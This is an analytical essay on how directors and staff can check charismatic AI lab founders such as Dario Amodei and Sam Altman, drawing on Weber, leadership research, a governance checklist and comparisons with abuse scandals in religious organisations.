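# Holding charismatic founders of AI labs to account

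## What charismatic authority is and why AI founders have it

Charismatic authority is power that rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional personal qualities rather than on rules or custom. The German sociologist Max Weber set out the idea in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), part of *Economy and Society*, mainly to describe prophets and war heroes. It also fits the founders of several AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best-documented cases are Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and Sam Altman, who co-founded and runs OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT. Many people work for these men or invest in their companies because they think the founder sees where the technology is going and trust him to steer it.

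Directors, employees and officials therefore need to know what can stop a leader whom everyone trusts because of the leader's vision. Company law provides some ways to restrain or remove a leader, but the people who have to use them are often the same people who trust the leader. Even a lawful dismissal may not last. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Spiritual organisations have faced this problem for much longer, and their abuse scandals show in detail how an organisation fails to check a leader whom its members revere. The comparison does not imply that any AI founder has committed similar abuse.

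### Why people obey

Weber observed that no system of authority relies for long on pay, habit or affection alone. Rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command, and Weber classified authority by the basis of that belief. Under legal authority, people obey rules, and they obey a person only as the holder of an office and within its limits. In Weber's description, the office has a defined sphere of competence, subordinates have the right to appeal to a higher level, and officials' own property is kept strictly separate from the organisation's. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief whose position custom has sanctified, and custom also binds the chief. Under charismatic authority, named after an early Christian word for a gift of grace, people obey a particular person because they trust in that person's revelation, heroism or example.

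Weber defined charisma by how followers regard a leader, whether or not they are right. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. Calling an AI founder charismatic in this sense describes how staff and investors see the founder, and leaves open whether the founder deserves their trust. Followers, however, come to regard recognition of the leader as a duty, and the leader treats those who hold back as failing in it, so disagreement begins to look like a defect of character.

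The leader must also keep proving their charisma, originally through miracles and later through victories or benefits for their followers. A leader who goes without success for long tends to lose the following. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after droughts and floods and might even have to abdicate. This need for proof is a check on the leader's power, but a poor one, because it acts late and depends on success rather than conduct. A leader who misuses power can keep their followers by continuing to succeed.

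A better check on charismatic authority is hard to design because, as Weber put it, such authority is "foreign to all rules". In the pure case, the leader's helpers hold no offices with fixed powers, precedent doesn't bind decisions, and the leader steps in whenever he finds someone inadequate to a task. Weber's model was the prophet who cites what is written and then announces something else. A written limit on such a leader lasts only until he gives a reason for lifting it, because followers will judge the reason by who gives it.

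Weber did not expect to find any of these types unmixed, and an AI lab, with its employment contracts and payroll department, is plainly a mixture. Its founder has both the legal authority of an office and the staff's personal devotion, and an outsider can hardly tell which of the two people are obeying until they conflict. Weber used the term "routinization" for the process by which authority tied to one person passes into offices, rules or inheritance. A lab routinizes a decision when it replaces the founder's judgement with a procedure the founder cannot waive.

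### What a check has to contain

People use "accountability" for almost anything commendable in an organisation, which makes it hard to say whether a given leader is subject to it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens proposed a narrower meaning for the study of European government, and it also works well for companies. A leader is accountable in this sense if he must explain and justify what he did to a forum, meaning a specific person or body that can question him and pass judgement, and if he may face consequences when the judgement goes against him.

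Several familiar arrangements fall short of this. Publishing documents is not enough, because nobody in particular has to read them and judge. Nor is an explanation that the leader is free to withhold, or consulting people before a decision, which Bovens classed as participation. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. A safety team that sees everything but can only advise lacks the power to impose consequences. A board may be able to dismiss a chief executive, but it lacks the information to use that power if it learns only what the chief executive tells it.

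A company's board of directors oversees it and appoints or dismisses the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day and answers to the board. A controlling shareholder has enough votes, alone or as a group, to decide who sits on the board. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and a trust with a special class of shares appoints most of its directors, according to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026), published in The Information. All these positions carry formal power, which comes from laws, charters, share votes or contracts. A founder can hold more than one of them at a time, and so be among the people who judge the founder's own explanations.

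### Why AI labs suit this kind of authority

In Weber's account, people recognise a charismatic leader out of enthusiasm, or out of despair and hope. Barisione argues in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber* that, in much of Weber's writing, circumstances activate charisma, and charisma attaches to roles and institutions as well as to individuals. If so, some of the awe people feel for an AI founder comes from the position, and a successor could inherit it.

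The circumstances favour charismatic authority. AI leaders talk about the future in terms of deliverance and ruin, and they mean it literally. Amodei has written of a "compressed 21st century" in which a hundred years of progress arrive in ten. He also told his staff in a 2022 memo that he saw a 20 to 30 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. The Washington Post found the memo in court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Post's report. In January 2026 he published an essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describing a "rite of passage" that would test humanity. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*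 that Altman constantly compares himself to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) calls such beliefs eschatology, the theological term for beliefs about last things, and argues that they are shaping how companies develop AI behind closed doors.

This changes how arguments inside a company go, though it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. At a meeting in 2026, one of Anthropic's directors suggested that the company use its success to promote the benefits of AI, as Microsoft and Facebook had promoted themselves in their boom years. Amodei refused, saying the stakes this time were "more existential", according to an attendee whom Weinberg and colleagues interviewed. He may well have been right about the advertising, but a director who argues from other companies' experience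 has no answer to a leader who believes that no other company has been in this position.

Few people can test what such a leader knows. Most directors, investors and officials cannot judge for themselves how close a model is to being dangerous, and experts disagree so widely that laypeople end up choosing whom to believe. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, had "zero concerns" about human extinction and thought Amodei "deluded".

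Insiders may be no better placed to check a founder's claims. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a conversation with an unnamed co-founder of the company in late 2022, when he was deciding whether to take a job there. Vendrov said that government would act on AI far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that this was the moment he decided to join. He was a junior employee writing from memory, and he warns that he gives only the gist of the dialogue. By his account, he had no way to check the co-founder's claim of private access, but it outweighed his own view and a competing offer from OpenAI.

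Followers can also see Amodei's success as strong proof of his foresight. In 2019 OpenAI, where he then worked, was developing GPT-2, an early language model whose reading comprehension the company itself described as rudimentary. The model still alarmed Amodei, who thought that such a system could reason about almost anything and would keep improving with more data, training and computing power. He later recalled not knowing whether he was "crazy or prescient". The models did keep improving. Weinberg and colleagues reported that by August 2026 outside firms put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at about $70 billion. When the company listed its shares in November, less than six years after its founders left OpenAI, the market valued it at more than $2 trillion.

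Amodei's forecasting record is good on AI capabilities but weaker on other questions. An Anthropic executive close to him told the same reporters that the company had predicted the capabilities of its systems very well and the speed of their adoption less well. As a result, it bought too little computing power and had to pay a premium for more. Skill at forecasting what models will do also doesn't make someone a good judge of who should control them. The forecast of a one-in-four chance of catastrophe is hard to check, because any number of years could pass without disaster and it could still be right. Amodei's success with testable predictions has led his followers to trust him on claims that can't be tested, at least not in time to be of use.

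### Recruiting believers

Weber wrote that a charismatic leader calls people to his staff for qualities like his own, rather than having them apply in the usual way. AI labs do advertise jobs, but some select for belief. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an account of the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz (2026), reports that OpenAI's early recruits accepted pay cuts on the promise that they were going to save the world.

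Anthropic has formalized the selection with a "culture interview" for every candidate, including back-office applicants. In *Scoop*, an Axios report on the process (Mills, 2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic one day gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares went to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a script, so other candidates remember a milder question about safety and revenue. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary from their own lives. According to *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, the culture interviewer can veto even a candidate who excels in every technical round. An engineer who had been through the process told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that recruiters sometimes call an applicant's former colleagues and friends to ask about the applicant's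 character.

Weber thought that genuine charisma involves contempt for the steady pursuit of income, and Vendrov recalls a similar attitude at Anthropic. He says a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had done, and left it somewhat unclear whether the job depended on his answer. He also recalls a co-founder objecting to an evening of free sushi because rice and beans would have set a better tone. That attitude is harder to maintain in a rich company. The columnist d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calculates that the average employee held about $59 million at the opening share price. A source told Mills that Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reported in December that Amodei has asked new hires to tell the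 rivals they turned down why they did so, because he thinks a rival who hears the same explanation five times will get sick of it.

A company that believes its product could be dangerous has a good reason to hire people who would put safety above the value of their shares. Those people can believe in the mission without believing in the founder, and Huxiu reports that a well-argued challenge to Anthropic raises a candidate's score. The interview may therefore bring in people who argue about how Anthropic pursues its mission. It is less likely to bring in people who doubt that the world is safer with Anthropic leading AI development, and those are the people who would ask awkward questions about its leader.

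### How the founders lead, and why they say they do it

Amodei leads largely by writing and speaking. One major investor told Weinberg and colleagues that he was "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO". Every two weeks he talks to the company for about an hour, with a document of three or four pages, on strategy, geopolitics and the state of AI. Employees call these talks "Dario Vision Quests", a name he at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. Between talks he posts long messages and answers questions on Slack, the company's internal chat system. He leaves much of the ordinary management to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

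Amodei's own explanation is more mundane. In an interview summarised for Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*), he said that he spends a third or more of his working time on the company's culture, because he can no longer weigh in on every technical decision and wants everyone working towards the same goals. He wants to be known for telling staff the truth, including about problems, without the defensive language that companies use in public. This is a reasonable way to run a firm of several thousand people. A person close to him told Weinberg and colleagues that anyone can argue with him on Slack and that he replies in good faith, as a peer would.

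By Bovens's definition, the talks and the Slack replies provide a good deal of information and some real questioning, but no consequences. Amodei decides what to disclose, and an employee who finds his answer unconvincing can keep arguing or resign. Early in 2026 Anthropic, citing competition and the lack of regulation, dropped a written pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. In November, before ringing the opening bell for the company's shares, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. The written pledge had limited value because the company could always revise it by itself, but it gave outsiders a text to hold the company to. The November promise depends more on trust in Amodei.

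The warnings also have a commercial side. Fortune (2026) described Amodei's January essay as a marketing message as much as a prophecy, since the work that makes Anthropic's models safer also makes them more reliable for business customers. It added that this did not make him insincere. A director doesn't need to decide which motive is stronger, because checks on a leader need to catch sincere mistakes as well as hypocrisy.

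Reporters have written more about whether people can believe Altman than about how he inspires them. He defends moving fast. *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, an essay about him in The Common Reader, cites his view that "contact with reality" trains the technology for the future, and his remark that moving at speed in uncharted waters is an incredible experience. At a trial in May 2026 over his past dealings with Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, he testified that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", in the words of an Associated Press report in Fortune. Some former colleagues have disagreed. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled about seventy pages of memos alleging that Altman had misled executives and directors, and told a board member that Altman was not the person who should have his "finger on the button".

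Sutskever's phrase implies that somebody will have a finger on the button. The founders of Anthropic had reasoned in a similar way when they left OpenAI in late 2020. Opposition to Altman united them, and someone who often talked to them at the time recalled grown adults saying that he would bring about the end of the world. Weber observed that when two leaders both claim charisma, there is no rule to decide between them, only a contest in which one side must be in the wrong. The rivalry between the labs has been somewhat like this, and it has drawn attention to which founder deserves the power and away from what would limit whoever has it.

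Critics sum this up with the word "cult". Palazzolo reports that some researchers call Anthropic's employees "cultish", d'Ancona puts "cult" in his headline, and an Anthropic hiring manager once texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. That text reads as a joke, and some of the harshest descriptions of Amodei come from people in open dispute with him. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, called him "an ideological lunatic" after Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. "Cult" is a critics' label rather than a finding, and it doesn't much help someone designing a check on a founder, because it suggests that the danger lies in followers who have stopped thinking.

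Vendrov's memoir describes a different sort of follower. He writes that his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership was very responsive to criticism. Within weeks of starting, he doubted that the company's safety research would keep working as models grew, and by December he felt instinctively that the work did not matter. Nobody silenced him, but he could not win any of the arguments, so he concluded that he needed better ones and resolved to work harder.

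## How to tell whether trust in a founder has replaced checks

Oversight of an admired founder can weaken gradually, without anyone planning it. The company does well and people credit the founder. Employees and directors who disagree begin to doubt themselves, as Vendrov did at Anthropic, or leave. Admirers fill the empty board seats. When the founder asks for an exception to a rule, the board grants it, because the cause is good and the founder has earned its trust.

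Any of these steps can be sensible at the time. A founder who has been right five times deserves more credence, but by the sixth decision the company may have lost everybody who would have noticed a mistake. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly by studying executives of large companies and volunteers in experiments, and the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

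### Success makes leaders look charismatic

A chief executive may seem charismatic because the company has succeeded. *Does CEO charisma matter?* (Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2006) compared 770 questionnaires from the top management teams of 128 chief executives of major US corporations with the companies' stock-market and accounting results. Executives saw their chief executive as more charismatic after the company had done well, but perceived charisma did not predict better performance later. This was true even after the researchers allowed for how uncertain the company's environment was, although one might expect an inspiring leader to help most in uncertain times.

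The study sampled 128 companies, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from charisma, but it does suggest that admiration partly reflects past results. If every executive at a lab calls the founder extraordinary, a new director learns that the lab has been doing well, which the accounts already showed.

LSE's *When do charismatic leaders rise to the top job* reports Jacquart and Antonakis's finding that charisma also made the most difference when nobody could tell whether an organisation was performing well or badly. In their experiment, it helped somewhat even when the signals were clear, and it could earn a leader the benefit of the doubt when performance was poor. An AI lab's revenue is a fairly clear signal, but its safety record is not, because a lab that has caused no disaster may have been careful or lucky. A founder is therefore likely to get the most benefit of the doubt on safety,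 where a mistake could do the most harm.

All of this depends on how researchers measure charisma, and *Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) argues that most of them measure it badly. One common definition describes charismatic people as those who have profound effects on their followers through the force of their abilities. A study that starts from this definition can't test whether charismatic leaders are influential, because it has already assumed that they are. The most popular measure, the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, asks people who work with a leader to rate statements such as "displays a sense of power and confidence". But leaders may well display more confidence because the company is thriving for unrelated reasons. The leader's personality, or the resources the company provides, can also raise both the ratings and the results. Statisticians call this problem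 endogeneity, and a larger sample does not fix it.

The criticism most weakens studies that use ratings of charisma to predict performance. It does less to weaken Agle and colleagues' main finding, that ratings follow results, which is roughly what the critics would expect. Antonakis and colleagues propose defining charisma instead as signalling by a leader that draws on values, symbols and emotion. By that definition, a charismatic person may have no influence, and the signals may be inaccurate about the leader's competence. The social psychologist Nicholas Emler, in *Charisma: Not a Recipe for Better Leadership*, agrees that earlier definitions were fuzzy but disputes the link that Antonakis draws between charisma and successful leadership. Antonakis (2018) replied that the older research had produced "confounded and spurious findings". Neither side gives a director much reason to treat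 a stirring talk as evidence of a sound decision. The dispute is also a reason to examine recorded events, such as votes, waivers and resignations, rather than try to measure the founder's charisma.

### Doubters give way or leave

Deferring to an expert usually saves time and prevents mistakes, but it becomes dangerous when people stop evaluating what the expert tells them. In a brain-imaging study that seems to show this happening, Schjoedt and colleagues (2011) scanned Christians as they listened to speakers they believed had healing powers. Activity fell in the frontal networks that support executive functions such as planning and control, according to the systematic review *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, which interprets the drop as a suspension of critical evaluation. *A review of the neuroscience of religion* describes the experiment as a test of what listeners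 assume about a speaker's abilities.

The study was small, and its interpretation goes beyond what the scans show. Those brain regions have many functions, so we can't tell from lower activity in them which thoughts a person has stopped having. Christians listening to a healer are also very different from engineers listening to a chief executive, since the engineers may argue with him afterwards. Vendrov's memoir is more relevant because it comes from an AI lab, where he deferred without thinking any less critically.

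Confidence in a founder can rise in staff surveys because doubters have left, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 employees doubt the founder's judgement. If 20 of them leave and the lab replaces them with people who joined because they admire the founder, the share of doubters falls from 30 per cent to 10. OpenAI lost a group of Altman's critics at once when the founders of Anthropic left.

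The founder is badly placed to notice any of this. In the main study of *The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (Vergauwe and colleagues, 2018), 306 managers took a personality test that treats people as charismatic if they score high on being bold, colourful, mischievous and imaginative. Then 4,345 superiors, peers and subordinates rated the managers' effectiveness out of ten. Their ratings rose with charisma up to about the 60th percentile, just above the average for working adults, and then declined, while the managers' ratings of themselves kept rising.

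Another study, of 287 managers, found the same curve and suggested a reason for it. The most charismatic managers were strong on strategy but neglected the day-to-day work of carrying it out. Delegation, such as Amodei's to his sister, can remedy that weakness, but it does not correct a leader's inflated view of his own effectiveness. That takes feedback from people who can safely give it. The findings may not carry over to founders, since the participants ranged from supervisors to general managers and their co-workers judged only how effective they seemed. The researchers also acknowledge in their summary, *Too Much Charisma Can Make Leaders Look Less Effective* (2017), that they did not study the leaders' circumstances and that in calm conditions more charisma might simply be better. Hogan Assessments, which republished the summary, sells the test the researchers used.

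### Directors stop adding anything

A board of distinguished people can still have little effect on the chief executive. Researchers at the business school INSEAD followed 300 large US companies between 1997 and 2006 to see where their strategies came from. INSEAD Knowledge reports that companies with narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from firms where the chief executive had worked, and were less likely to follow strategies their other directors had seen elsewhere. The most narcissistic chief executives sometimes seemed to do the opposite of what their directors had experienced, as if to show that they knew better.

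Charisma and narcissism differ, and a founder may ignore other companies' experience simply out of conviction, as Amodei did when he told a director that the stakes were higher this time. The effect on the board is much the same. If directors' experience carries no weight in argument, they can restrain the founder only by voting, and they will be slow to do that if they owe their seats to the founder. The INSEAD study did not examine how the chief executives chose their directors, so it does not show whether such leaders pick loyal boards or wear down independent ones.

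Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, studied narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Few chief executives would take a narcissism test, so the researchers used indirect signs: how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often press releases featured him, how much he said "I" in interviews, and how far his pay exceeded that of the next-best-paid executive. High scorers changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' results swung between extremes but were, on average, no better or worse than those of other companies.

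An investor who owns shares in fifty companies can tolerate wider swings in each company's results if the average is the same, because gains in some offset losses in others. But if one AI lab releases a model that helps someone make a weapon, another lab's good year won't offset the harm to the public. A record of bold decisions that turned out well on average is therefore a weaker argument for leaving an AI founder unchecked than for leaving a software founder unchecked.

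### A good cause excuses exceptions

A lab that believes the world is safer with it in the lead has a reason to bend its own rules, since any rule that slows it down also seems to make the world less safe. This argument may sometimes be right, but the lab can make it at any time, because there is always a rival. Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for dropping its training pledge in 2026.

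Psychologists have studied a related tendency, moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse afterward. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their equity. Such a costly pledge is good evidence of sincerity. If moral licensing is real, the pledge could also make the founders and the people who admire it a little too relaxed about the next awkward decision.

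The experimental evidence that a good record makes people freer to act badly is shaky. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment that Monin and Miller published in 2001. Participants picked the best of five job applicants, then said what sort of person would suit another job. For some, the outstanding applicant in the first task was a woman or a Black man, so choosing that applicant gave them a record of fairness. In 2001, participants with that record were more willing to say that a man, or a white person, would suit the second job better. Among 932 Americans in the 2024 study, the effect on racial preferences was almost nil, at 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations. The effect on gender preferences ran in the opposite direction, at 0.38 to 0.50. Other large replications have also failed, including one that tested whether people who consumed green products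 were more likely to cheat.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer a way to reconcile the results. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. Once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect was about half a standard deviation when others were watching and zero when nobody was. Many of the failed replications took place online, where participants are alone. On this account, people relax once they have a good reputation with others, and feeling good about themselves has little to do with it. The comparison is between separate experiments, which may differ in other ways too. The lapses in them were also small, and Rotella and colleagues don't expect the effect to extend to serious ones, such as stealing a car after giving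 to charity.

The finding is based on minor acts by volunteers, but it is relevant to founders because they have large audiences and valuable reputations. It also suggests that watching a founder may not be enough if the watchers are admirers. When a founder requests an exception, the board can ask how it would treat the same request from an unknown executive.

### The case for leaving founders in charge

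Checks have drawbacks. A founder with a secure position can do things that an ordinary chief executive can't, such as fund research that will take ten years to produce results, or settle a question in an afternoon that a committee would discuss for a month. The argument for giving a founder this security is especially strong at an AI lab, because someone must be willing to withdraw a profitable model if it turns out to be dangerous, and a manager whom angry shareholders can replace may not dare.

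In September 2026, Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" to Fortune's editor-in-chief, arguing that the company must be able to act against its shareholders' interests when its mission demands it (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*). He said that if AI development had to slow down, the decision would not be hard, and he would tell investors it was "extremely against your financial interest right now".

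*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that founders use their freedom well. It covers 2,327 large listed US companies from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive for at least part of the time. An investor who had put equal sums into the founder-led companies would have earned 8.3 per cent a year more than expected under a standard benchmark. Fahlenbrach put the advantage at 4.4 per cent a year after allowing for industry, company age, the chief executive's shareholding and other differences. Founder-led companies also spent up to 22 per cent more on research and development and up to 38 per cent more on capital investment, which is consistent with the argument about long horizons. Heavy spending can be a sign that nobody restrains the founder, but investors did not mark down these companies'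 shares when they announced mergers.

Showing that the founders caused the good results is harder, because founders tend to stay when their companies do well, and boards tend to replace them when the companies do not. For company valuations and investment, Fahlenbrach corrected for this using two facts that help predict whether a founder is still in charge but should not affect current performance: whether the company bore the founder's name when it went public, and whether it dated from before 1940. He did not correct the stock returns, which are the figures people quote. The sample also has survivorship bias, because it starts with companies that had already grown large. It leaves out founders who ruined their companies in the third year, or whose investors forced them out before the company went public.

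Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Fahlenbrach cites an earlier study of 47 founder-led companies that found no overall effect on returns, and *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) lists several studies that concluded founders were bad for performance. It also quotes Bob Lutz, a former vice chairman of General Motors, who called the typical founder "dismissive and intolerant of 'lesser' mortals".

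Returns on multi-class shares, which give founders more votes than their stake in the company would, are consistent with Fahlenbrach's findings. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has tracked 9,253 US stock-market listings since 1980. Lichtenberg reports from Ritter's data that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Across all industries, both groups trailed comparable stocks, the 924 multi-class companies by 1.9 per cent and the 8,329 single-class companies by 9.7 per cent, according to Ritter's table, *IPOs Dual Class*.

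Ritter's averages include companies that did badly after listing but leave out companies that never listed. A few very large companies can also raise such an average a lot. The founders who can persuade investors to accept weak voting rights are those with the best prospects, so the shares may have done well because the companies were already promising. Investors now accept those terms often: 41 per cent of companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

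Even if founder control raises returns, neither Fahlenbrach's figures nor Ritter's can show whether a founder would give up profit for safety, and neither can Altman's promise to investors. A founder with enough power to defy shareholders for the mission also has enough power to abandon it, and in both cases the founder decides what the mission requires. The case for founder authority is strongest for research direction, products and long-term spending, where speed and conviction help and mistakes mostly cost money. It is weak for releasing dangerous models, waiving safety rules and choosing directors. A company can let the founder decide freely on the first group and put checks on the second.

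### A checklist

These questions are meant to uncover evidence that a check has worked. A director, trustee or prospective employee can put most of them to a lab within a few weeks. Nobody has tested them as a set, and the answers don't add up to a score.

| Sign | Question to ask | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Which major proposal from the founder has the board refused or forced the founder to change? | The minutes record a refusal on something the founder cared about, and the founder complied. | "We always reach agreement", or the only refusals were over trivial matters. |
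| Dissenters | Where are the last five people who opposed the founder on an important decision? | Most still have their jobs and responsibilities, and those who left speak freely. | Nobody can name them, or they have lost their jobs, their teams or their access to directors. |
| Information | Who tells the board about safety problems? | The head of safety briefs directors with the founder out of the room. | Directors see only what the founder's office prepares. |
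| Directors | Who proposed each director, and what would each lose by opposing the founder? | Someone else ran the search, and no director relies on the founder for money or standing. | The founder proposed most of them, and admiration for the founder is what they have in common. |
| Exceptions | How often has the lab waived its own safety rules, and who decided? | A written list gives each reason, an expiry date and an approver who does not report to the founder. | The founder decides, the reason is always urgency, and nobody keeps a list. |
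| Mistakes | What has the founder got wrong, and what changed afterwards? | People at different levels describe the same mistake and a decision that it altered. | Every failure was the fault of subordinates, rivals or bad luck. |
| Substitution | Would staff accept these arrangements if the head of a rival lab were in charge? | Yes, because the limits would bind anyone. | No, because "ours can be trusted". |

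It is best to ask several people the questions separately and to request documents, because loyal staff can sincerely give reassuring answers that are wrong. If there are no recorded refusals, the founder may be consulting early and withdrawing weak ideas before a vote, but then there should be drafts that changed. Information deserves more weight than anything else in the table, because directors can't use their other powers on a problem they never hear about.

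Pellam is an invented lab with 1,100 employees and a board of seven. Its founder, Joan Tierney, correctly predicted two leaps in what AI models could do, and staff tell every new recruit about those predictions. A new director spends a month reading minutes and talking to people.

In Pellam's third year the board refused to let Tierney buy a chip designer. She badly wanted the company, but she dropped the plan after arguing for a fortnight, which is a good sign that she would accept a refusal. Since then the board has approved all nineteen of her major proposals unanimously. Two directors who voted against the purchase have retired, and Tierney suggested both of their replacements.

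The head of model testing asked for a six-week delay to a release and got one week. She kept her job and salary, so the personnel department counts her as a dissenter who stayed, but she now reports to the head of product and has not spoken to the board since. Pellam's rules require four weeks of outside testing before any release. Tierney has waived this requirement for three of the last five models, each time because a rival was about to launch, and told the directors afterwards. When the new director asks what Tierney has got wrong, people readily mention a failed robotics project, which Tierney closed and wrote about frankly, but nobody can think of a mistake about safety.

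Pellam probably still has a check on Tierney's spending, though an ageing one, but it has lost its check on her releases. The director should ask that the board, not Tierney, decide on waivers, and that the head of model testing brief directors in private every quarter. Tierney would keep control of research and products, so the usual arguments for founder authority give her little reason to object. If she agrees, the director will find out whether the rule binds her the next time a rival announces a launch and she wants to release in nine days.

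## How spiritual organisations failed or managed to stop abusive leaders

Companies rarely publish accounts of how their directors came to defer to a founder. Some religious organisations have, because they let outsiders read their files and interview their members after an abuse scandal.

This section compares five leaders. Sogyal Rinpoche, a Tibetan lama also known as Sogyal Lakar, founded Rigpa, an international network of Buddhist centres. Ravi Zacharias, a Christian speaker and author, founded Ravi Zacharias International Ministries (RZIM), which argued publicly for Christianity. Jean Vanier founded L'Arche, a federation of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Sogyal kept his position for more than twenty years after the first lawsuit against him, and Zacharias and Vanier both died with their reputations largely intact. Richard Baker was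 abbot of San Francisco Zen Center, and Marcial Maciel, a Mexican priest, founded a Catholic order called the Legion of Christ. Both lost power while they were alive.

The leaders' misconduct varied in severity. Maciel sexually abused at least 60 children, according to the Legion's own 2019 report. Lewis Silkin, a law firm that Rigpa hired, concluded in 2018 that Sogyal had probably subjected some of his closest students to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Witnesses told Miller & Martin, the law firm that investigated Zacharias, about unwanted touching, sexual messages and rape. A commission of scholars identified 25 women who had experienced a sexual act or intimate gesture involving Vanier between 1952 and 2019, and it assumed that the true number was higher, according to CFJC Today's *Report finds that L’Arche co-founder Jean Vanier sexually abused 25 women* (2023). Baker's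 case was much milder, as his students objected to an affair and to his spending.

The evidence is uneven too. The most thorough source is the L'Arche Study Commission's *Abuse and psychological coercion* (2023). Its six researchers, among them historians, a sociologist and a psychiatrist, met monthly for two years, interviewed 89 people and worked through the archives of the Vatican and several religious orders. By contrast, the consulting firm Guidepost Solutions wrote that it was "not confident" RZIM had handed over everything relevant, according to Religion News Service's *Guidepost report*. No independent investigator has reported on Baker, so the evidence about him comes from journalism, the Center's own magazine and a history by Michael Downing.

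| Question | Rigpa (Sogyal) | RZIM (Zacharias) | L'Arche (Vanier) | Zen Center (Baker) | Legion of Christ (Maciel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authority did he claim? | A master whose every act was a teaching | A defender of the faith with a spotless character | A spiritual guide with secret "graces" from the Virgin Mary | The only American heir of the Center's founding teacher | The founder, whom members vowed never to criticise |
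| Who knew? | Senior figures, from 1994 | Some knew of odd payments and travel; investigators found nobody who knew of the abuse | A small secret circle; Rome knew about his mentor | Senior priests knew of the spending, and by 1983 of an affair | His victims; the Vatican had complaints from the 1970s |
| Where did complaints go? | To his own students | To him and a few loyal directors | To church superiors, who kept them secret | To senior priests and the board | To Rome, which shelved them |
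| What could the board do? | Cut ties with him, but it deferred to Rigpa's international body | Investigate and dismiss him | Bar him from any role, but it lacked the facts | Remove him, though he had worked around it | Very little; only the pope could overrule him |
| What ended it? | A public letter from eight students | His death, then press reports | His death | A revolt by senior members | A Vatican inquiry, reopened in 2004 |
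| What rules followed? | A code of conduct and an outside council for complaints | Consultants proposed named, independent directors | A listening service outside its operational structures | Several abbots at a time, with limited terms | No more vow against criticism; a new constitution |

### Obedience, and what can replace it

Rigpa taught obedience most explicitly. In the tantric Buddhism that Sogyal practised, a student who has accepted a lama as master tries to see whatever the lama does as the act of an enlightened being, so a student who believed this had to take a blow as a lesson. Patrick Gaffney, an original trustee of Rigpa's British charity and one of Sogyal's closest students, still held this view in January 2018, when he told the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, that he had seen about half a dozen physical acts by Sogyal but wouldn't call them violent,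 and that Sogyal had meant them as teaching. The commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2020) criticised the safeguarding policies of Rigpa's international body because they blurred the line between consent and submission and gave students too much of the responsibility for their own safety.

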